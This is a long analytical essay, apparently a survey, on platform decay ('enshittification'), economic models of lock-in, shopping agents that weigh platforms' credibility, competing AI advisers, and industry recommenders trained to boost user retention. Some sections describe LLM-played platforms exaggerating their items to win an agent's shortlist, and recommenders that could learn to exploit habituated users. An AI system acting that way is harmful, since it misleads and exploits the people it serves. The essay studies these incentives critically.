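The writer and activist Cory Doctorow introduced the word "enshittification" in 2022, according to the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Cory Doctorow* (2025). In his account, platforms first treat their users well, then exploit them to benefit business customers such as advertisers, then exploit the business customers too, and finally die. Krugman, in *The General Theory of Enshittification*, argues that the logic applies to any business with network effects, and that economists already know it as penetration pricing.

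The constructed example covers only the step from the first stage to the second. A similar condition could hold for advertisers, who will put up with worse terms if the users they want to reach are all on one platform. Neither the example nor Krugman's small model supports the final stage. In his model, the firm suddenly raises its price, and its customer base stops growing but does not collapse. He compares this to Facebook.

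Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, assesses the thesis using economic theory and evidence, and accepts part of it. He agrees that platforms favour different groups at different times. His summary of the article, *“Enshittification”, Explained*, gives the example of ride-hailing apps that cut drivers' bonuses once they had enough drivers, and turned to attracting passengers. He also agrees that dominant platforms can exploit their position. Because users often pay nothing, this exploitation tends to take the form of more advertisements, biased rankings or careless handling of data.

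Belleflamme rejects the claim that platforms can take all the value, because users who feel exploited leave, which makes the network less valuable. Similarly, the platform in the constructed example can take at most 1 + b − w, or 0.9 out of a total of 1.3, when adoption does not harm non-users. Belleflamme also observes that dominant platforms rarely fail because they extract too much, and often survive in a worse but still profitable state.

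He counts customers as exploited when early bargains are weak and later extraction is strong. By this standard, the customer who pays 7 and then 13 has not been exploited, but one who pays 10 and then 13 has.

Belleflamme adds too much competition as a cause of decay. Chinese food-delivery platforms spent billions on discounts, which pleased customers at first. They also squeezed restaurants and riders, and Belleflamme argues that worse conditions for riders can soon mean worse service for customers. In the constructed example, competition can only help, because the service has just one kind of user and creates a fixed amount of value.

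He presents the thesis as a claim that decline is inevitable, but Doctorow's claim in the Financial Times essay *‘Enshittification’ is coming for absolutely everything* is weaker. Doctorow attributes the decline to specific decisions by real people, which others can reverse. *Breaking free* (2026), a report from the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), likewise calls the decline "not a natural law" and blames trapped consumers, excluded competitors and weak enforcement. In all these accounts, managers decide to make the service worse, so the accounts are not evidence that a learning algorithm would do so unprompted.

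### When the best contributors leave first

All users in the constructed example leave at the same point, so the platform can go right up to it. Zhang (2025), in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, models two platforms whose users differ and write the content themselves. A user's utility from platform j is

Q_j + βn_j − a_j,

where Q_j is the average quality of its users' contributions, n_j its share of all users and a_j its amount of advertising. The weight β, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across users, is how much a user cares about the size of a platform compared with its quality. Users who care more about quality are assumed to contribute better content. The quality of a user's contributions is a constant minus λβ, so a higher λ means a stronger link. A platform earns its amount of advertising multiplied by its share of users.

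Suppose first that λ is 0, so that everyone's contributions are equally good, and that the smaller platform has no advertising. If the larger platform sets its advertising at 0.12, the users who care least about platform size leave. Their departure makes the larger platform less attractive, so others follow, until a fifth of the users have gone. At 0.13, users keep leaving until none remain.

The dominant platform can take at most 0.125, which is a quarter of the 0.5 that the average user places on having everyone on one platform. In the constructed example, it took the whole network benefit. Network effects keep users on a platform, but they also speed up departures once some users begin to leave.

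If λ is above 0, the users who leave first are also the best contributors. Average quality is then higher on the smaller platform by λ/2, and the limit on advertising falls to

1/8 − λ/2.

With λ = 0.1 the limit is 0.075, and with λ = 0.2 it is 0.025. A dominant platform must therefore restrain its advertising if its content depends on people who would tolerate only a few ads.

The formulas in the paper do not support Zhang's further conclusion that a dominant platform at this limit leaves its rival with no profit and takes the whole market. A rival with no advertising would have a quarter of the users, and one with advertising of about 0.056 would keep 8% of them and make a small profit. If the dominant platform chooses first, the same formulas imply that it should advertise only about 0.005 more than Zhang's limit and leave the rival about 9% of users.

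Zhang illustrates the model with Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum that has kept its users despite its toxic content. The American Economic Association set up more professional alternatives, which failed. If toxicity takes the place of advertising in the model, the forum was not toxic enough to lose its users. The example does not test the model, since nobody measured the forum's toxicity or the level at which users would leave. Because each platform in the model chooses its advertising only once, the model shows how much a dominant platform can take, but not whether it took less while it was growing.

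### When a better rival makes the feed worse

In the constructed example, a better rival helps users because they all know what is good for them. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where many users do not. An incumbent and a rival each choose the share h of their feed to fill with harmful content. This content lowers users' well-being but makes them spend more time on the platform, which earns the platform money. Rational users take the harm into account when they choose a platform, and naive users ignore it. If both platforms choose the same h, the incumbent is better than the rival.

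With the numbers from one of the paper's examples, a user of the incumbent spends 6 + 2h units of time there and gains

h² − 15h + 10.

A harmless feed therefore gets 6 units of time and gives the user a payoff of 10, while a wholly harmful one gets 8 units and gives the user a payoff of −4. In this example, 10% of users are rational and the other 90% always choose the incumbent.

Without a rival, if the incumbent shows only harmful content, it loses the rational users and gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units of time per potential user. If it lowers the harmful share to 70%, the most that rational users will accept, it keeps everyone and gets 7.4 units per user, so it prefers the second option.

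Suppose a rival could offer a harmless feed worth 1.25. To keep the rational users, the incumbent has to reduce its harmful share to 61%. It then gets 7.22 units of time, still slightly more than 7.2, and all users gain 1.25. If the rival's harmless feed were worth 2, the incumbent would have to reduce the harmful share to 55% and would get only 7.11 units. It would do better to give up the rational users and show the others only harmful content.

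But if the incumbent were certain to do that, the rival could add harmful content until the rational users gained nothing, and the incumbent could then easily win them back. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both platforms choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can do better by changing its own strategy. The last row of the table follows from these probabilities.

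| Value of the rival's harmless feed | Incumbent's feed | Naive user's gain | Rational user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 70% harmful | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 61% harmful | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Wholly harmful about 90% of the time | about −3.5 | about 0.2 |

A regulator who made the rival better, for instance by requiring the incumbent to share data, could thus harm nearly everyone. The harm comes from splitting the market. Once the rational users have a good alternative, the incumbent does better by letting them leave, and none of its remaining users object to harmful content. Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that, for given platforms and users, users are better off in any equilibrium where everyone chooses the incumbent than in one where some choose the rival.

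In this example, improving the rival's feed from 1.25 to 2 turns a gain into a loss only if between about 10% and 11% of users are rational. If more are rational, the incumbent keeps all the rational users and the better rival benefits everyone. If fewer than about 7.5% are rational, the incumbent ignores them whatever the rival does, and a better rival only takes more from the rational users it already has. Banchio and colleagues have no estimate of the real share but plan to study it in separate work.

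Warning labels that made 12% of users rational would reduce the harmful share to 55% even with the better rival, and everyone would gain 2. A rule capping the harmful share of any feed at 90% would also make this outcome possible, because it would lower what the incumbent can earn from naive users alone. In both cases, all users would be on the incumbent, and Banchio and colleagues warn that such concentration may reduce later innovation and entry.

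The platforms in this model make their choices once and at the same time, so there is no early period in which they treat users well. Adding network effects does not change the possible outcomes, but makes it easier for the incumbent to keep everyone.

### Data and habit

In another version of their model, Banchio and colleagues assume that all users are rational but that some are captive to the incumbent because of switching costs, addiction or the fear of missing out. If many users are captive, the incumbent exploits them and lets the others leave, but if few are, it serves everyone better and keeps the whole market. Making it easier to leave can therefore increase the incumbent's market share, so a large share is not a reliable sign of lock-in.

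Data can give the incumbent an advantage that users cannot take with them. In the constructed example, if a rival without the data can offer at most 0.8 instead of 1, the incumbent has to give users only 0.5 instead of 0.7. If users moved together, they would stay connected to each other, but the rival would still lack the data, so the incumbent would have to give 0.8 and could keep 0.2. Coordination therefore removes the lock-in that comes from other users but not the lock-in that comes from data. Banchio and colleagues expect advances in AI to help newcomers if data are portable, and to strengthen the incumbent if they are not.

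A recommender's knowledge of a particular user acts as a switching cost, and so does the user's habit. If a long-standing user's switching cost is 0.2 in the constructed example, the platform can lower u from 0.1 to −0.1, as it could when adoption harmed non-users. But here the switching cost builds up separately for each user, so a platform could exploit its longest-standing users while it was still small.

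Farrell and Klemperer distinguish switching costs that arise only once, such as learning to use a new product, from those that recur with every switch, such as returning rented equipment. Someone who has learned to use both services can later move freely between them, so a single paid trial of a rival might permanently weaken this kind of lock-in. They also cite psychological research finding that people come to prefer products they have already chosen or been given. A trial might weaken that preference too, but it could equally create a new one for the rival.

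The recommender partly controls users' habits, whereas it does not control the number b in the example. Banchio and colleagues do not study biases that platforms themselves shape, leaving them to future research. A recommender that valued later rewards would have an incentive to favour habit-forming content, even if this reduced immediate engagement, because users with stronger habits will accept less. A recommender with γ = 0 would have no incentive to give up immediate engagement, but it might still form habits if the most engaging content was also the most habit-forming.

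## Software agents that compare platforms for the user

In most of the models so far, a user settles on one platform, and trying another takes effort. A software agent could make that effort instead. The user tells the agent what they want, the agent passes the request to several platforms, and each replies with an item and a description of it. The agent then picks an item or draws up a shortlist. Trying a rival takes the user almost no effort, because every platform competes for every request.

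In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask when users would gain from an agent that compares platforms for them, rather than staying on their original platform. Platforms can overstate the value of their items, and the agent learns an item's true value only if the user consumes it.

### Wider choice and exaggerated descriptions

In their model, an item has a true value r to the user, between 0 and 1. Each platform chooses a level of exaggeration λ, also between 0 and 1, and reports the value as

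r + λ(1 − r).

An honest platform has λ = 0. A platform with λ = 0.5 reports an item worth 0.5 as 0.75, and one with λ = 1 reports every item as worth the maximum.

The agent keeps a credibility record for each platform, which estimates how much the platform overstates the value of its items. Each record starts at zero. The agent scores an item by subtracting the platform's record from its reported value, and usually picks the item with the highest score. A parameter ν sets how random the choice is. After the user has consumed the item, the agent compares its true value with the reported value and moves that platform's record a fraction η of the way towards the observed overstatement. The other platforms' records do not change.

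Zheng and colleagues split the change in the user's welfare into two parts:

change in welfare = gain − distortion.

The gain is what the user would get from the agent if it knew every item's true value, minus what the original platform provides. The distortion is what the user loses because the agent has to work from reports and records instead.

Without credibility records, the distortion can eliminate the entire benefit of comparing platforms. If all its rivals claim the maximum, a platform that claims less gets chosen less often, so it does best to claim the maximum too. The agent then cannot tell the items apart and picks at random. Zheng and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium, but they do not show that platforms learning by trial and error would reach it.

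With records, they prove that the change in welfare is at least

gain − (nΨ/T + δ/(2ν)),

where the bracket counts as 1 if it exceeds 1. Here n is the number of platforms and T the number of requests each user makes. Ψ depends on ν and η, and is about 13.4 at the values in most of their experiments (ν = 0.1 and η = 0.2). The last quantity, δ, is the most by which any platform's overstatement to a user varies over time.

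The term with n/T is the loss from learning which platforms to believe. The agent needs a separate record for each platform, and each request lets it check only one. Adding users does not reduce this loss, because each agent learns only from its own user. With 16 platforms, the term falls to 0.05 after 4,096 requests. It is above 1 for the first 214 requests, so the theorem gives no guarantee for someone who makes one request a week for four years.

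However, users can benefit well before the theorem guarantees it. In a simulated market with 16 platforms, one clearly better than the rest, the theorem guaranteed a benefit only after 1,465 requests, but users were already better off on average after 128.

### Worse off at first

Users can do worse at first than if they had stayed on their original platform, even when the agent has access to a much better one. Suppose the original platform always provides items worth 0.5, one new platform provides items worth 1, and 30 others provide worthless items. All 32 claim the maximum value, and the agent fully corrects a platform's record after one experience (η = 1). Under Zheng and colleagues' formula, the user gets an average of at most 0.094 per request over the first 16 requests, compared with 0.5 from the original platform.

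The agent loses so much because it treats every platform's claims as true until it finds them false. Even after it has found the best platform, it rates the worthless ones it has not yet tried just as highly. The loss is temporary. In large markets of this kind, where the agent chooses with little randomness, slightly more than two requests per platform are enough for the user to come out ahead overall.

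This result applies to one way of choosing between platforms. An agent would lose less if it stayed with a platform once that platform had proved excellent, or if it started with low estimates of platforms it had not tried. But low initial estimates could also make the agent slower to discover a better platform, which would protect the incumbent.

### Synthetic markets and Amazon products

Zheng and colleagues simulated markets with 128 users, each making 4,096 requests. In the synthetic markets, they generated users' interests and platforms' items at random. In the others, they divided 2,048 musical instruments and accessories from Amazon among up to 32 invented platforms. An item's value was its similarity to the request, on a scale from 0 to 1.

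The table gives the average change in utility per request relative to the original platform, in markets with 16 platforms. The learning platforms used a bandit algorithm to choose among five levels of exaggeration.

| Market | Platforms' exaggeration | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Fixed, different for each | −0.007 | 0.055 |
| Synthetic | Always the maximum | −0.062 | 0.030 |
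| Synthetic | Learned | −0.039 | 0.048 |
| Amazon | Fixed, different for each | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Amazon | Always the maximum | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Amazon | Learned | −0.014 | −0.008 |

Records helped in every case, even when all platforms always claimed the maximum. When they do, a platform's score is 1 minus its average overstatement, which is roughly the value it usually delivers. The agent can therefore learn which platforms suit its user even if none of them becomes honest. The benefit took time and did not reach every user. With learning platforms in the synthetic market, users were still behind on average after 64 requests, and about a third were behind at the end.

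On the Amazon data, mean utility stayed below that of the original platform. With learning platforms, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.0160 to 0.0004, so it is unclear whether users lost, but there is no sign that they gained. The best item from 16 platforms was on average only 0.039 better than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the synthetic market, and the randomness in the agent's choice lowered utility by 0.046. Users would therefore have lost slightly even if every report had been true, so exaggeration was not the main reason for the result. When Zheng and colleagues made the choice less random, the average change rose to 0.006, but the interval still included zero.

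These numbers are weak evidence about real shoppers. The measure of value was almost uncorrelated with ratings in one sample of Amazon customers and negatively correlated with them in another. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with predicted ratings, users gained 0.009 on average with learning platforms. But the predictions were no more accurate than those of a simpler model that ignored how particular tastes match particular products. Whether the agent beats the original platform in these simulations therefore depends on the measure of value, while records help under both measures.

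### Building a good record and then using it up

A platform could try a bait-and-switch with its credibility record, much as it could with the trust it gains before adoption. Suppose a platform that has been honest, and so has a record of zero, starts to claim the maximum for items worth 0.5. With η = 0.2, the agent corrects for 0.10 of the 0.5 overstatement after one bad experience, 0.24 after three and 0.45 after ten. The platform can exploit its reputation for only a handful of requests from each user, a far shorter period than the lock-in in the previous section allows.

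The theorem does not cover this case. Steady exaggeration does no lasting harm because the record cancels it, but a switch from honesty to exaggeration makes δ large. With ν = 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds once a platform's overstatement varies by 0.2.

The experiments do not test it either. The learning platforms' bandit algorithm has no input for how much users trust the platform, so a platform cannot learn to be honest at first and then mislead users once they trust it. Zheng and colleagues also fix the items each platform offers and reward the platform according to the items' true value to the users who take them. A platform in this model can mislead users about its recommendations, but it cannot make the recommendations worse or gain from doing so.

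### Competing for a place on the shortlist

Platforms in the model exaggerate by inflating a number, whereas real ones would write persuasive text. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, by the same research group, tests the use of such text with large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots, playing the platforms, the agent and the shopper. For each request, the experimenters took a customer's Amazon purchase history for musical instruments, video games or sports goods, hid the last item the customer had bought and rated highly, and had an LLM write a request that this target item would suit. Six platforms each proposed one item and wrote a short case for it, the agent ranked three of them, and the simulated shopper bought one or none.

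The experimenters compared the agent with a shopper who enters one platform at random and sees three items from its catalogue. The target was among the candidates about 20% of the time with a single platform and nearly 90% of the time with the agent, and shoppers using the agent bought it more than four times as often. Most of this difference follows from the experiment's design. Each item was always on one platform and had a 10% chance of being on each of the other five, and a platform that carried the target offered it at least 80% of the time. A random platform would therefore offer the target about 20% of the time, and at least one of the six would offer it about 87% of the time. Real shoppers don't choose platforms at random, so the agent's advantage would be smaller in practice.

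Adding platforms did not always help. Going from 6 to 24 platforms raised the chance that at least one proposed the target by 8 percentage points, but lowered the chance that the shopper bought it by 13 points, because more proposals competed for the three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six raised the chance that it included the target by 38 points, but raised the chance that the shopper bought the target by only about 2 points.

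A third of the platforms in the market were instructed to stress evidence and limitations when describing their items, a third to balance benefits against drawbacks, and a third to exaggerate, with confident, one-sided praise but no invented facts. Without credibility records, the exaggerating platforms took 73–78% of first places. With records, they took 36–41%, close to their share of the market, and shoppers bought the target 5.8 points more often.

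These records are short notes on whether the shopper's later experience matched what the platform had said, not on whether the shopper was satisfied. In one case, a platform recommended a speaker for a guitar but warned that it was designed for bass and might sound different. The shopper disliked the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform still got a good mark because of its warning. Since a platform can earn good marks by being honest about poor recommendations, an agent must also judge the items themselves to find good ones.

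The exaggerating platforms still lost share when the experimenters used four different LLMs as judges and when they moved the catalogues between platforms. But all the shoppers and their reviews were simulated, and the platforms never changed how they described their items. A platform that saw its share falling might learn subtler ways to persuade.

Exaggeration matters most when platforms sell the same things. When all six platforms had identical catalogues and there were no records, several kinds of platform usually proposed the item that came first, and the agent chose the exaggerated description of it in 97.5% of those cases. So giving a rival the incumbent's catalogue would not be enough to make platforms compete on quality.

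### Advisers with opposite interests

Credibility records work by detecting platforms that mislead users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition can sometimes give providers of AI advisers an incentive to offer honest advice, even when every provider has its own agenda. Several providers first commit to how their advisers will behave. The user then chooses an adviser, asks for advice and acts on it. Providers care about what the user does, regardless of whose adviser the user consults.

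The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to the user's own utility, apart from a constant. No single provider's utility has to be close to it.

Collina and colleagues give the example of doctors whose advisers are sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drugs A and B each suit half of all patients, and that a patient gains 0.6 from the drug that suits them and 0.3 from the other. Company A values the patient's gain but gets an extra 0.4 whenever a doctor prescribes drug A, so it wants every patient to take drug A. Company B is in the same position with drug B.

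| What the doctor prescribes | Patient's gain | Company A's utility | Company B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Always drug B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Whichever suits the patient | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In every row, the average of the two companies' utilities is the patient's gain plus 0.2, because one company or the other always gets the extra 0.4. The condition therefore holds exactly. Suppose neither adviser is informative and doctors always prescribe drug A. If Company B then offers honest advice, doctors will prefer it, which raises Company B's utility from 0.45 to 0.80 and lowers Company A's by only 0.05.

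The general proof works the same way. If users were getting worse advice than a perfectly aligned provider would give, any provider could win them over by giving the aligned advice instead. In equilibrium, no provider gains from doing this, so the weighted average of their utilities can't rise either. But that average moves with the user's utility, which would rise, so this can't be an equilibrium. If the average differs from the user's utility by up to ε, users who pick the single best adviser get within 2ε of the utility an aligned one would give them.

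The condition fails when providers share a bias. If some patients need no drug, extra income still biases both companies toward prescribing something, and no weighting cancels this. With equal weights, the average overvalues every prescription by 0.2 relative to no prescription. Similarly, if two video services both want people to stay up late, competition between them may help a user find the better video, but it gives neither service a reason to suggest going to bed.

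It also fails if the providers care only about their own sales, because the average is then the same whatever the patient needs. A recommender paid only for engagement resembles such a provider. But it also benefits from being chosen, whereas a drug company need not care about being chosen as long as the doctor prescribes its drug. The theory therefore fits advisers sponsored by sellers better than it fits most recommenders.

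Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by having an LLM judge films and ethical dilemmas under 100 rewordings of the same instructions. A weighted average of the judgements was much closer to the target than the best single set of judgements, which supports the idea that independent errors cancel out. The test does not cover commercial interests that bias judgements in the same direction, since those errors are not independent.

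### One policy for everyone or one for each user

Real providers serve many users, whose interests may conflict. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and find that users can be better off if providers treat each user separately.

Their counterexample has two providers and two users. Each user can guess which of many equally likely states is true. In a version that fits their construction, there are 20 states, a correct guess is worth 1 to the user, and not guessing is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.05 on average, so uninformed users don't guess. Provider 1 gains 0.25 if user 1 guesses correctly and 0.75 if user 2 does not guess. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users reversed.

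If each provider must give both users the same information, both providers prefer to stay silent. Each provider gets 0.75 from silence but would get 0.25 from telling everyone the state. Silence leaves the users with 0.1 instead of 1.

If providers can talk to each user separately, provider 1 tells user 1 the state, and provider 2 tells user 2. Both users then get a payoff of 1. The providers get 0.25 each, less than when both were silent, but neither can do better by returning to silence alone. Collina and colleagues prove that personalisation protects users whenever a version of the averaging condition holds separately for each user. The arrival of a new user with unusual interests does not weaken this protection, though it could weaken it if all users got the same policy.

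In the previous section, personalisation had the opposite effect because it let a firm exploit its old customers while competing for new ones. In this model, by contrast, users can freely choose any provider. Personalisation makes a provider compete for each user who can leave, but it also lets the provider take more from each user who cannot. Providers in this model also commit to their policies, so they cannot attract users with one policy and then switch to a worse one.

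Survey data offer some support for the averaging condition. Collina and colleagues found that weighted averages of LLMs' answers matched the answers of American demographic groups fairly well, and that the match improved as they added more models. But they used each model's answers to represent its provider's interests, and those answers may not reflect what earns the provider money.

### Which kinds of lock-in an agent removes

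An agent removes most of the effort of searching. It might help more by countering inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality, which were larger reasons for staying with Google in the study by Allcott and colleagues. The agent compares platforms at every request, even when the user is not paying attention, and it replaces the user's guesses about a rival with experience of using it. But an inattentive user may not adopt an agent.

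An agent also lets the user choose from more than one platform's catalogue, as long as the platforms respond to its queries. Both studies with shopping agents assume that every platform does. An incumbent that gains from lock-in would have a reason to refuse, and neither study models that decision.

Other users help keep a person on a platform, and whether an agent weakens this effect depends on what those users contribute. In the condition for staying, v + b(n) ≥ W, the benefit b(n) protects a platform because users lose it when they leave. A user who gets one film recommendation from a rival gives up no friends, so b(n) counts on both sides of the condition and the platform has to match the rival's recommendation. But if the user wants to see posts from friends who use only one network, an agent can't get those posts anywhere else.

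An incumbent also keeps its advantage in data. If it recommends better because it has learned from more people, a good agent will keep choosing it. The agent's occasional random choices would give rivals some data, as do users who pick a firm at random in the model of Mansour and colleagues, but a rival learns very little from one user's requests. The poorer of the equilibria that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe could therefore persist unless many agents moved their users' requests to a rival together.

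An agent may help users act less out of habit, because a person who states a request before seeing any items may choose less impulsively than one who opens a feed. But someone who opens a feed out of boredom has no request to give the agent.

The agent may also create some lock-in, because a new agent would have to relearn which platforms to believe. Pooling records across users speeds up this learning. In the experiments of *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, exaggerating platforms took 39% of first places in the first 50 rounds when all users shared one set of records, and 57% when each user's agent had its own. After 200 rounds, the difference was at most about 2 percentage points. Pooled records would therefore give an agent with many users only a brief advantage, at least when platforms do not change their behaviour. The agent's knowledge of its own user's tastes would be harder to replace,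 unless the user could transfer it to another agent.

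## Deployed recommenders trained to bring users back

A company can record only what users do inside its own app, so a user who has switched to a rival looks the same in its logs as one who has gone to bed. The company sees only that the user clicked on nothing, came back late or never came back. Rivals hardly figure in the training of production recommenders. The outside option affects training mostly through these signals, which several companies have made part of the reward.

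### A reward for coming back

If leaving ends the stream of rewards, a recommendation is worth

immediate reward + (chance that the user returns) × (value of a returning user).

An item that gets fewer clicks can therefore be the better one to recommend, as in the departing-bandits model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users click on video A and 93% return after seeing it, while 50% click on video B and 95% return. If the platform shows B from the next visit on, a returning user will make an average of 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 clicks, ignoring discounting. Showing A now then yields 0.6 + 0.93 × 10 = 9.9 expected clicks, while showing B yields 10.

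Now suppose that some users have all their friends on the platform, and 99% of them return whichever video they see. For these users, A earns more reward than B by a tenth of a click per visit. A recommender trained on the same reward formula as before would switch them to A if its input distinguished them from other users, even if they still liked B just as much. A retention reward therefore protects users only to the extent that their return depends on the recommendations. This is one way the bait-and-switch that Carvalho conjectured could arise without anyone designing it.

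### YouTube, Meta and Spotify

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes SlateQ, a method they tested on YouTube. The model adds a "null item" to every list of recommendations, and a user who picks nothing counts as having picked it.

The difficulty that SlateQ addresses is the number of possible lists. Twenty videos can form 1,140 different lists of three, and YouTube has far more than twenty videos. Ie and colleagues assume that a user picks at most one item at a time, and that only this item affects what the user does next. The value of a list is then the sum, over its items, of

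(probability that the user picks the item) × (long-term value of the item once picked).

The recommender can therefore learn one value per video instead of one per list. A video's long-term value is the engagement it gets plus the discounted engagement that follows. Visits to the homepage may be hours or weeks apart, so Ie and colleagues discount by elapsed time, and a late return counts for less than a prompt one.

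Ie and colleagues ran SlateQ for three weeks on a small share of YouTube's users. The control group's recommender had the same inputs and neural network but was trained for immediate engagement. Sessions under SlateQ had consistently more engagement time, though the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart. It does not report whether more people kept using YouTube. The algorithm given for the live test leaves out the null item when it estimates the value of the next visit, and rescales the click probabilities to add up to one, as if every visitor clicked on something.

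In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues at Meta (2023) started with a system that ranks recommendations by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted conversion rate. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants from the user, such as a purchase or a subscription. They added an estimate of the user's later conversions to the score and kept the estimate's contribution below 8%. If a user did not come back within 15 days, they set the value of everything after the last interaction to zero.

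Conversions rose by 4–10% over six weeks, with 40 million users in each group, while the number of recommendations shown stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues use conversions as a proxy for long-run engagement, but the advertiser gains from a conversion even if the user later regrets it. They also assume no network effects, so that each user's interests develop independently of everyone else's, which is a strong assumption for a company best known for its social networks.

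The system also gave little weight to distant conversions. Xu and colleagues put its implied discount factor at about 0.8 per day, which makes a conversion a month away worth about a thousandth of one today. A recommender with this discount factor gains almost nothing from short-term losses that lead to more conversions months later.

Spotify looked further ahead. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, score a podcast that a user has never tried by

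(probability that the user listens) × (1 + expected days of listening to it over the next two months).

Maystre and colleagues call the two factors "clickiness" and "stickiness". The shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they go back to. To estimate stickiness, the researchers followed people who had discovered a show anywhere in the app, including through search. The estimates predicted the behaviour of banner listeners almost perfectly, even though people who search for a show might be keener than those who tap on a banner.

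In the first live test, each user received one recommendation. Among the 63% of users for whom the tested policies did not all choose the same show, the long-term policy led to fewer first listens than a policy that maximised them. But these users spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show over 60 days under the long-term policy, and listened to it on 32% more days. A second test changed a whole row of podcast recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, podcast listening across the app was 1.7% higher. The effect took weeks to build up, so a short test would have missed much of it.

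These gains may benefit listeners, but a company trying to make leaving harder would also want them. All the shows in the first test were exclusive to Spotify, so listeners who left would have had to give up any of those shows they had made a habit of. The recommender was not trained to prevent departures as such. Maystre and colleagues assume that users close their accounts at a fixed rate, whatever the app recommends.

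### Rewarding the time between visits

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, made return itself part of the reward at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. If T₁ is the time between the first session and the second, T₂ the time between the second and the third, and so on, their recommender tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

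The recommender sets the weights of eight predictions that other models already make about each video, such as whether a user will watch, like or share it. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

When people return also depends on weekends, news and other things unrelated to the videos. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual gap between visits by a predicted one, so that the recommender is rewarded only when users return sooner than expected. They cap the ratio at three, so the penalty for a user who stays away for a year is no larger than for one who is merely very late. They also reward watch time and interactions directly, because the gaps are a slow and noisy signal.

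Cai and colleagues train separate policies for highly active and less active users, because highly active users return quickly anyway and would otherwise dominate the training data. This is statistically sensible, but it also lets the recommender treat people with a strong habit differently from people without one, which the switch from B to A in the example above requires. Cai and colleagues do not say how the two policies' recommendations differ.

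Cai and colleagues compared the system with a standard method for tuning the weights. After about 100 days, users opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and next-day retention was 0.053% higher. The researchers regard even a 0.01% change in retention as statistically significant on a platform of this size.

Their discount factor was 0.95 per session, so a gap 100 sessions ahead counts for 0.6% as much as the next one. A heavy user may have 100 sessions in a few weeks. Like Meta's system, this one could not learn a strategy of treating users generously for a year and then stopping. But extracting from users who are already attached doesn't require such a strategy, as the constructed example of a platform with network effects showed.

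### From actual returns to stand-ins

In later work on short-video platforms, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, divide the credit for a user's return among all the items in the session before it. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes reinforcement learning at Kuaishou that assigns value to the lasting relationship between a user and the author of a video or live stream. *RecoMind* plans only within one session. In a test on 40 million users of a video service, it raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% over a policy that planned one step at a time. *SWIM* (2026), also from Kuaishou, concerns the last stage of ranking, where the software compares about 70 complete lists and shows the best one.

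Other companies now reward behaviour that tends to precede a return instead of the return itself. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that predicts whether users will go back to pictures they have saved. At Netflix, *GenRec* (2026) gives more weight to viewing that was linked to members' return in past data, because true long-term measures are "noisy and delayed". Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give further reasons for avoiding reinforcement learning at Pinterest: it needs a lot of data, there are too many possible recommendations, and a reward designed for the home feed may not suit search.

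The table gives percentage changes relative to a control group.

| Source | What the system rewards or predicts | Length of test | Return | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Short gaps between visits | Over 100 days | Next-day retention +0.053% | – |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value*, Kuaishou | Lasting ties between users and authors | November to December 2024 | Weekly retention +0.021% | Watch time +0.131% |
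| *SWIM*, Kuaishou | Quality of whole lists | 7 days | 7-day retention +0.048% | +0.351% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Pinterest | Returns to saved pictures | 2 months | Clicks on saved pictures +0.95% to +1.42% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Pinterest | Saves and similar actions later in the session | 3–4 weeks | Weekly users +0.1% | +0.10% |

In the two Kuaishou tests with figures for both, time spent rose six or seven times as much as retention. Most of the extra time therefore probably came from longer use by people who would have opened the app anyway. On Pinterest, time spent and retention rose by about the same amount.

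Gains for current users can also come with losses elsewhere. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a new Kuaishou recommender that the company judged mainly by time spent and seven-day retention. Likes, comments and similar reactions rose by 9.6–29.2%, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. This drop could eventually hurt viewers too if new creators stop posting.

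#### How Pinterest chose its stand-ins

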